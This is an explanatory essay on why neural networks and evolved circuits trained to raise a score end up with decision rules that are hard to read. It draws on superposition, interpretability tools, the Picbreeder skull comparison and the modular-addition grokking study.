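# Why systems trained to score well make decisions people cannot read

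## What a performance score does and does not control

For many tasks, programmers no longer write the rules by which a computer system makes decisions. They write a training procedure and choose a metric, a number for the procedure to raise or lower, such as prediction error, games won or predicted clicks. Training then adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the system, until its outputs score well. The result is a decision rule, the computation that turns an input into an output, and it can work very well without anyone being able to say how. Learned opacity is the difficulty of understanding this rule that remains even when an investigator has full access to the trained system, including every parameter. Researchers have found it in chess programs, language models, social media feeds and medical predictors. A learned rule may be hard to understand because it is disordered, because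 it is ordered in an unfamiliar way, or because it is enormous. Sometimes the main obstacle is instead that a company withholds the rule.

### Thompson's tone circuit

A clear early case comes from electronics. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to make a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. His material was one corner of a reconfigurable chip, 100 cells whose functions and connections depended on a string of 1,800 bits. He started with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and computed

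score = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

where i is the output voltage added up over a burst and k₁ and k₂ are calibration constants. High scorers left more offspring, with mutations, in the next generation. After about 4,100 generations the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

The formula does not measure what happens between input and output, where the circuit worked oddly. It had no clock, and its cells react in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance dropped when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected the rest of the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, it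 lost about 7 per cent of its score.

Later analysis explained much of how the circuit works. It is inactive during the high half of each wave and settles on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half. Investigators worked out how the later stages turn a small difference in the first oscillations into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells sit beside signal paths with critical delays. They never established what stores the length of the wave while the circuit is inactive. They guessed that it was a slow charge on some stray capacitance, but could not get a simulation or a copy built from separate chips to work.

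### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable parameters. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts each one slightly in the helpful direction. Then it takes the next batch. This is gradient descent, and a large network may go through a great many such steps. The quantity that falls is the loss:

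L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x for an input, y for the right answer and f_θ(x) for the network's output. The function ℓ assigns each output a penalty, such as the square of its distance from y, and E averages the penalties over the examples.

The parameters enter this formula only through f_θ(x). If two settings θ and θ′ give the same output for every input, every term in the average is the same for both, so L(θ) = L(θ′). This holds even if one network is easy to understand and the other is not. Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual evaluation metrics likewise require only predictions and true labels. He infers that if people also want an interpretation, they must have some objective that those metrics leave out.

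The average covers only the inputs that occur in the data, so networks with equal scores may still produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. And although the loss at a given moment depends only on outputs, the next training step depends on how the parameters produce them. Two networks that currently give the same output for every input can therefore learn different things from the same new example.

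### One function, two hidden layers

A small network predicts taxi fares from the distance d in kilometres and the waiting time w in minutes, in a town where the fare is 2d + w. The two neurons in its hidden layer, between input and output, only add and multiply for now. In the plain version, one neuron holds the distance and the other holds the waiting time. The second version rotates the hidden layer by about 37 degrees (the angle with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6) and rotates the output weights to match.

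| | Plain network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | d | 0.8d + 0.6w |
| Second hidden neuron | w | −0.6d + 0.8w |
| Output | 2 × first + 1 × second | 2.2 × first − 0.4 × second |
| Activations for 10 km, 5 min | 10 and 5 | 11 and −2 |
| Fare for 10 km, 5 min | 20 + 5 = 25 | 24.2 + 0.8 = 25 |
| Activations for 3 km, 4 min | 3 and 4 | 4.8 and 1.4 |
| Fare for 3 km, 4 min | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10.56 − 0.56 = 10 |

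The agreement holds for every ride, since 2.2(0.8d + 0.6w) − 0.4(−0.6d + 0.8w) = 2d + w. But 0.8 times the kilometres plus 0.6 times the minutes is a quantity with no common name. Someone who examined the rotated network's neurons one at a time would see each respond to both distance and waiting, in proportions that look arbitrary.

Training often adds a penalty on the parameters themselves, but the most common one, weight decay, does not favour the plain version. It uses the sum of the squared weights, which is 7 for both networks because rotation leaves it unchanged. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would favour the plain version, whose sum is 5 rather than 5.4. Designers have to add such a penalty deliberately, and a low sum is only a rough measure of readability.

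The same trick works wherever layers are linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Applying an invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model whose individual dimensions are totally different. Functions like ReLU act on neurons one by one, which makes the neurons' own axes special. The paper calls this a privileged basis. It makes features, the properties of the input that a model represents internally, somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u), so four ReLU neurons can carry either the plain pair or the rotated pair from the table, with identical fares. Larger networks can differ internally in far more ways and still produce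 the same output, as with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by very different internal means.

### Why unreadable rules can score better

In the cases described so far, a rule's readability does not affect its score. Under some conditions, however, rules that are hard to read score higher because they use resources more efficiently.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features are each present independently with probability p, and the network has one neuron to record them. It can dedicate the neuron to the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an average squared error of p. Alternatively, the neuron can store the first feature minus the second. The network then reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, and it is wrong only when both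 are present and cancel out. This gives an average error of 2p². When p is 5 per cent, the shared neuron's error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the dedicated neuron, and it remains lower as long as p is below one half. Training to reduce the error therefore pushes the network towards the shared neuron, even though that neuron responds to two unrelated features.

This is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A version with three features in two neurons comes from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, who use colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. A colour with amounts r, g and b of the three then gives the neurons these activations:

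first neuron = r − g/2 − b/2

second neuron = 0.87 × (g − b), approximately

Neither neuron represents a single colour. We read red back by measuring how far the pair of activations points along the red arrow, and do the same for the other colours. Pure red gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers red exactly. Red and green together at full strength give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right two colours appear at half strength. With all three present, different colours can land on the same point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), and white lands on the same point as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the activations determine the colour uniquely as long as at most two of the three are present.

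A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions only if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, each on its own axis, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wider layers have room for more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number of exactly perpendicular directions cannot exceed the number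 of dimensions.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, though they also observed that neurons with a single meaning seem rare in large language models. Neurons that respond to several things are not enough to show superposition, because the taxi network has them too, and it stores only two features in two neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping feature directions. A rotated layer with perpendicular feature directions does not meet this definition, even if its neurons each respond to several features, because rotating it back recovers every feature.

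The other pressure is that many solutions score well and few of them are easy to read. The taxi network's hidden layer works at any angle of rotation, but each neuron holds a single quantity, up to a sign, at only four angles. Thompson's score also allowed multiple solutions. It used an absolute difference, so a high output could mean either tone, and the best circuit switched from one convention to the other partway through the run without any effect on its fitness. Thompson considered this an advantage, because solutions are easier to find when there are more of them. The starting values, the architecture and the order of the data all influence which solution gradient descent finds, but none of them is there to make the solution readable.

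### Secrecy, learned opacity and the wrong metric

People complain of "black boxes" in situations that have little in common. A loan applicant may be unable to learn the rule behind a credit score even when the rule is simple. The American company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, which amounts to a weighted sum, and cites interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. But the company keeps its exact weights secret, and publishing them would remove most of the mystery. Thompson, by contrast, already had all 1,800 bits and the chip on his desk, so more disclosure could not have helped him.

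A badly chosen metric is a separate problem, and it can occur even with a rule that everyone understands. Thompson ran into it before his experiment worked. Without the two calibration constants, circuits that simply passed the input through to the output earned points from small quirks in the measurement, and the search got stuck on them. These circuits were easy to understand but useless. Calibration is harder when the aims are broader. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm that ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality together, when nobody knows how to write the last two as a function. Social media ranking can involve all of these problems in a single system, so it helps to ask each time whether the remedy would be disclosure, research or a different target.

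Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine 'thinks'* divides opacity differently. According to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), it lists three kinds: intentional concealment by companies or governments; technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialised skill; and the mismatch between machine learning's optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. Intentional concealment is the same as secrecy, and the mismatch with human reasoning is close to learned opacity. Technical illiteracy depends on who is looking, and training or a good interpreter can cure it. The list rightly omits the wrong metric, which is not a kind of opacity.

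Anders Søgaard names two kinds of learned opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why it gives the output it does for an input. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain how its training data led to its parameters. A model can have one kind without the other. A network with two parameters is easy to follow, but if it learned from thousands of shuffled examples, no one can reconstruct why the parameters have exactly their final values. A decision tree with a million nested if-then questions can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque, because each question may follow from simple statistics of the data even though no one can understand the whole tree.

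Søgaard argues that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, but that continuous values and non-linear functions are not. Søgaard also conjectures, more boldly, that no small model is inference-opaque. Thompson's 32-cell circuit looks like a counterexample. A possible defense is that counting cells understates the circuit's size, because it relied on analogue details of the silicon that would take many more numbers to describe fully. That seems fair, but it means we have to know which details matter before we can call a model small.

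### Whether hand-written systems are any clearer

If size is the main reason neural networks are hard to read, other large models should be hard to read too. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that logical and probabilistic models are no easier to interpret. His example is a textbook causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels "rain" and "sprinkler" make the model look transparent, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The model would have the same content if random strings replaced the labels, and the same equations could just as well describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth argues that finding out what an unlabelled node corresponds to in the world is the same task as finding out what a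 neuron corresponds to, and that we are no better at it. He considers the success of neural networks somewhat lucky, because their lack of labels at least makes our ignorance obvious.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes a similar point about complexity. If a transparent model is one whose calculations a person could step through in reasonable time, a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Labelled parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, so a reader who looks only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

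One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that the number of unlabelled parameters matters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 of them and a network needs 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. But neither is interpretable if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. The reader accepted most of the argument but thought the essay's title was too strong, which seems about right.

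Engineers break a design into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels, because they could not otherwise design the thing at all. Thompson points out that to design the evolved circuit on paper, a person would have needed the coupled equations for every piece of metal and doped silicon in it. Hand-written programs tend to be readable for the same reason, at least when new, since someone had to understand each part to write it. A label in such a program can be wrong, but it records what someone intended, so a reader can test the part against it. Training on a score does not require anyone to understand the parts. Wentworth and Lipton are right that using logic does not in itself make a system clear. A causal model with a billion nodes inferred from data would be as hard to read as any network, but it would also have been produced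 in much the same way, without anyone having to understand each part.

### Tools for opening a trained network

Researchers have a few standard tools for recovering a learned rule, and the taxi network is small enough to show what most of them do.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from activations. To look for distance in the rotated network, we can run the network on many rides, record the two activations each time, and fit a weighted sum of them to the known distances. The sum 0.8 times the first neuron minus 0.6 times the second predicts distance perfectly, so the information is present, although no single neuron holds it. This doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A weak fit also doesn't prove that information is absent. For a neuron that stores the difference of two rare features, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe explains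 only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a piece of information. The researcher removes or overwrites part of the network and sees what changes. Setting the second neuron of the plain network to zero lowers the fare for the 10-kilometre ride from 25 to 20, exactly the fare without waiting. Doing the same in the rotated network lowers the fare to 24.2, which has no clear interpretation. Subtracting the direction that the probe found instead changes the activations from 11 and −2 to 3 and 4, and the fare becomes 5, the charge for waiting alone. Ablation gives clear results when the researcher removes the right part or direction, but finding it is much of the work.

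Thompson ran an early ablation study by freezing cells. His program picked cells at random, fixed each at 0 or 1, and kept the change if the score did not drop. The test missed some cells in one corner because each had so little effect on its own, but freezing all of them together noticeably hurt performance. To finish identifying which cells mattered, he had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

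In neural network research, a circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. To show that a circuit exists, researchers trace which neurons feed which, propose what each part contributes, and check by disabling parts (ablation) that the behaviour depends on them in the proposed way.

The remaining instrument addresses superposition. If a layer's activations h are a sum of a few feature directions out of a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that does this. It first computes a strength for every entry in its list, z = ReLU(Eh + c), and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

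ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, b and c are learned offsets, E is a learned matrix, and n is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the basic version, training lowers ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ). The squared term rewards an accurate copy, and the λ term keeps most of the strengths at zero, so each input activates only a few entries. A person then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and tries to say what those inputs have in common.

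The sparse autoencoder is itself trained against a score, so everything said above about scores applies to it too. It may spread one feature of the network over several entries. Shi and colleagues also report that, on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones. They therefore grade claims about a feature on a scale of six levels. The lowest level requires only that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than chance. Higher up, changing the feature must change the network's behaviour through the pathway the researchers claim, and at the top the explanation must predict the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

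## Two neural networks that draw the same picture

Researchers need probes and sparse autoencoders because a neuron in a large model can receive too many inputs for anyone to inspect its behaviour on all of them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by studying networks so small that everything a neuron does fits into one image. They compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from a website where people bred pictures for fun, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

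### Networks whose neurons are pictures

Each network draws a single image, one pixel at a time. It takes a constant and the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every position in a 256 by 256 grid produces the picture. Kenneth Stanley, one of the four researchers, introduced such networks in 2007 and called them compositional pattern-producing networks.

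The picture therefore records the network's output for all 65,536 inputs on the grid. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel position, and those activations form an image, so a researcher can see at a glance what the neuron does for every input.

The neurons use a mixture of functions, including sine waves, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetric, so symmetric images are easy to produce. For example, a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives information about horizontal position only from this neuron and from d, which also doesn't depend on the sign of x, the two halves of the image match whatever the later neurons compute.

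### Two routes to a skull

The website, Picbreeder, showed visitors 15 images and let them pick one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' networks, and the site displayed the offspring. NEAT starts with very small networks. Its mutations alter weights and sometimes add a neuron or a connection, so the networks grow over the generations. Visitors could publish images they liked, and other people could continue breeding from them. Nobody set a target, so a visitor whose egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding for a teapot. The site ran from 2008 until around 2016, and its records cover 9,758 published images with their ancestry (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*).

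This process produced the skull indirectly. Left-right symmetry appeared in its ancestors between iterations 20 and 36. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth came later, and the image began to resemble a skull only after that.

For the second route, Kumar and colleagues first tried three times to train the evolved network's own architecture from random weights, but each attempt got stuck on a poor image. They then rearranged the architecture into ordinary layers. They sorted the neurons by what each depends on, and wherever a connection skipped layers, they inserted neurons that pass a value along unchanged. The evolved network performs exactly the same computation in this layered form. Finally, they connected all the neurons of adjacent layers with new random weights and ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reduce the squared difference from the evolved skull at every pixel. The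 resulting skull looks identical to the evolved one. Since the evolved solution fits into the layered architecture, gradient descent could in principle have found it.

### What the neurons showed

In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Apart from repeats, the network contains just 24 images. Some correspond to the overall shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The trained copy has 12 layers of lopsided patterns and becomes symmetric only at the output layer. Many of those patterns are full of fine detail that looks little like a skull.

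The researchers also swept single weights, gradually changing one number while keeping the others fixed and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained copy, the sweeps mostly bend or break up the skull without any recognisable theme. The researchers selected the published examples, which they say show each network in its best light while representing most of its sweeps, and also released the full set.

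A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The evolved apple network has separate parts for the background, the fruit and the stem, and one of its weights swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues describe the trained copy as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information about one concept is split among disconnected pieces that do the same job. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent concepts separate.

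A single row of pixels with two bright spots for eyes is enough to show the difference. Let h(t) be a bump that is brightest at t = 0 and falls to zero by t = 0.2 on either side. Two formulas for the row are:

unified: h(|x| − 0.5)

fractured: h(x − 0.5) + h(x + 0.5)

The unified and fractured formulas give the same brightness at every position, with eyes at 0.5 and −0.5. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the unified formula moves both eyes outwards. In the fractured formula, the same change to the first 0.5 moves only the right eye, so someone who wants a wider face has to find and change two numbers. In an entangled network, one neuron might produce both the right eye and a nose, so increasing its output weight would brighten both.

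The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a specific objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to develop fractured and entangled internal representations. Pixel error measures only the output image, so a network scores no better for drawing both halves of the skull with the same machinery. Kumar and colleagues expect the consequences to appear when a network has to go beyond its data, for example to imagine a different face or learn another skill. If they are right, trained networks are hard to read partly because they are disordered inside, and better reading tools would only reveal that disorder more clearly.

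### Whether a rotation hides the order

The taxi network showed that a tidy layer can look untidy when read one neuron at a time. The trained skull network might look untidy for the same reason. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that this problem extends well beyond networks that draw skulls, using examples that include recurrent networks of 256 units trained on neuroscience tasks.

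Kumar and colleagues tested this by computing the principal components of each layer, which are the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, and drawing those as images in place of the neurons. The result was slightly more organised but still far less so than the evolved network. Because principal components may not line up with meaningful features, they also made sweeps that do not depend on the choice of axes. They picked a layer and a column of its weight matrix at random and shifted the whole column in a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one still distorted in meaningless ways.

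Algebra supports their answer for symmetry. Any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is itself symmetric, so if all the patterns in a layer are symmetric, no rotation can make them asymmetric. The trained skull's layers are therefore not rotated versions of fully symmetric ones. They could still contain some symmetric combinations. In the fractured row of pixels, for example, neither eye is symmetric, but their sum is. A random direction mixes everything in a layer, so it would probably miss a few clean combinations like this. Even so, a rotation seems unlikely to account for most of the difference between the two skulls.

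The unusual mixture of functions does not seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained standard networks with only ReLU neurons, the hidden images contained skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer. However, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment in *Are UFOs Real?* and found that some neurons in the ordinary trained network do capture the butterfly's symmetry.

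### What caused the difference

The cause is much harder to establish, because the two routes differ in many ways. In Picbreeder, people selected the images, the networks grew from almost nothing, and there was no fixed goal. The trained copy had a fixed architecture and a fixed target, and nobody looked at the intermediate images. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much NEAT contributed. They suspect that the order in which features appear matters most, since the evolved skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that didn't yet look like skulls. They also point to a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT without human selectors to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Those networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a target does harm even when NEAT is the search method, although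 the extra size doesn't necessarily mean the networks were fractured.

Human taste may explain much of the difference. People like symmetry, as the researchers note, and may have kept symmetric images for their looks. The weight sweeps also favour the evolved network because changing a weight is one of NEAT's mutations, and Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated images for many generations. A network whose mutations tended to look good would have left more descendants. The network trained by gradient descent was not selected this way. It was trained on one still picture, which contains no information about how mouths open. The evolved network had no examples of moving mouths either, but the people who chose its ancestors knew how faces move.

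Three images are also a small sample from a site with thousands. The findings about evolved networks have some support beyond these images, and more than the findings about trained networks do, because a 2018 study of Picbreeder by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune found that factored networks were common there.

Later experiments have begun to vary one condition at a time. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse pattern of connections from an evolved network, randomised the weights of those connections and trained the network by gradient descent. Some of the hidden images were symmetric, though this depended heavily on the training settings. The team then developed a method that prunes a dense network by removing one of each pair of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical patterns and retraining the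 rest. In one case it reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearly symmetric patterns.

To measure the effect, they changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while networks from the new method scored above zero on all three. The score also peaked at a particular network depth for each picture, so architecture explains some of the disorder. The score is a rough guide, however, because a weight with no effect on the picture also passes. A high score means that the object survives small changes well, but it does not show that any single weight controls a recognizable feature, such as opening a mouth.

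Sheppard and colleagues, whose team includes Stanley and Joel Lehman from the original study, kept gradient descent and the fixed target but changed the metric. They added a second network that tries to compress each hidden neuron's image and rebuild it. In one version, the compressed form consists of only two numbers. The main network then trains to lower

pixel error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ rises from zero to 0.1 early in training. A regular pattern is easier to rebuild than an irregular one, so the extra term rewards regularity. In successful runs, the butterfly networks had many more symmetric neurons than the ordinary trained network, without any human selection or growing architecture. Other runs were less successful, depending on the random starting weights, and even the good networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly wrong. The evidence consists mainly of how the hidden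 images look. But it does weaken the original suggestion that good representations might require a search without a fixed goal. Gradient descent can get closer to them if someone adds a term that asks for regularity.

### The rerun with models as selectors

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with NEAT and 15 images per generation, but had vision-language models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, select the images instead of human visitors. Ten copies of the model worked in parallel on a shared archive. Each session lasted 20 generations and ended with one published image, and a run had 2,000 sessions. The models tended to publish many small variations on a few forms, and their archives were generally less varied than the human one.

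One run, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced a skull, and the researchers swept the network's weights as Kumar and colleagues had done. Unlike the gradient-descent copy's picture, this one changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull. But the researchers found no weight that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye, so the network fell between the two earlier ones.

This is one network with a much cruder skull, and the comparison is not quite like for like. Earle and colleagues displayed the weights that changed the most pixels, whereas the original study chose sweeps that showed each network at its best. A weight that controls one small eye could rank low by the number of pixels it changes. The search also had a goal, since Earle and colleagues instructed the models to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects. They mention that NEAT and the difference between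 the skulls could confound the result. Their experiment shows that a fairly robust network can evolve without human visitors, but it does not rule out the influence of human taste, because the models learned from material that people made.

### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as a metaphor for a language model, with each pixel position standing for a question and the finished picture for all the model's answers. The metaphor shows that a network can behave flawlessly and still be disordered inside. It gives little evidence of how often that happens in large models, which have different architectures and train on vast collections of examples instead of one picture. The researchers wonder whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually discover that skulls are symmetric, but they did not run that experiment.

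The best-known language model example from Kumar and colleagues involves GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues took this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. In April 2025, they found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4o, which could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence.

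Such failures show that a skill depends on its context, but not how the model arranges its computation. GPT-3 might have had a single adding procedure that received garbled numbers when the question was about poultry. Kumar and colleagues point out that a later model that answers correctly may have unified its arithmetic or may only have covered more cases with separate tricks. That is a fair reading of the skull experiment, but it means that no list of right and wrong answers can settle whether their hypothesis holds for language models.

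Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Investigators found that it tracked the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applied only after a move on square A4 with B4 and C4 occupied. Sheppard and colleagues, however, cite several studies of language models in which activations for counting, colours and days of the week lay along orderly curves. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and thinly covered ones in fragments. This is plausible but untested.

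They also have some evidence that regular internals help a network learn. They trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and measured how long it took to solve problems that were not in its training data. The median was 98,000 training steps with ordinary weight decay and 8,000 with the most effective version of their regularity term. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for large language models.

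Sheppard and colleagues do not treat every unreadable network as a bad one. They say that a representation can be orderly in a way people don't recognise, and that researchers cannot yet reliably distinguish this from fracture. The skull was an unusually easy case, because people already know skulls are roughly symmetric and an evolved network was available for comparison.

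## A small network trained to add modulo 113

The best-studied example of a learned rule that is orderly but unfamiliar comes from a network that adds numbers on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Modulo 113, the clock has positions 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A programmer can write this rule in one line. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113 from examples, then worked out what rule it had learned (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

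### The experiment

The network was a single-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 parameters. Its input was two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. An embedding of 128 learned values represented each number. An attention step then gathered information about a and b at the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depended on the inputs. The result passed through 512 ReLU neurons and a final matrix, which gave each of the 113 possible answers a number called a logit. The network's prediction was the answer with the highest logit.

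There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. Test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

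### From numbers to waves

The learned rule places the numbers around a circle. Number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each number is k positions on from the last, so k = 1 gives the usual order. Since k is whole, adding 113 to a number moves it k full turns around the circle and back to the same point, as modular addition requires.

For each frequency, the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention step and the ReLU neurons combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

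cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final matrix then computes, for every candidate answer c,

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

Each c has its own output, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that can be weights in the matrix. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

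The arithmetic is easy to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, w is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and

cos(w(5+4)) = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

sin(w(5+4)) = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

These are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. The cosines for the seven candidate answers are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
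|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the numbers next to it score almost as high. The problem is much worse modulo 113, where k = 1 alone would give those numbers 0.998 and the right answer 1. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

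### Evidence that the network uses this rule

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed, so they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary list of 113 numbers would need waves at all 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had sizeable waves at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those.

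The same five frequencies appeared at the output. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Each wave's contribution to the logits depends on the neurons' activations along one direction. For each direction, either cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in those activations. So the intermediate quantities in the derivation are present in the network.

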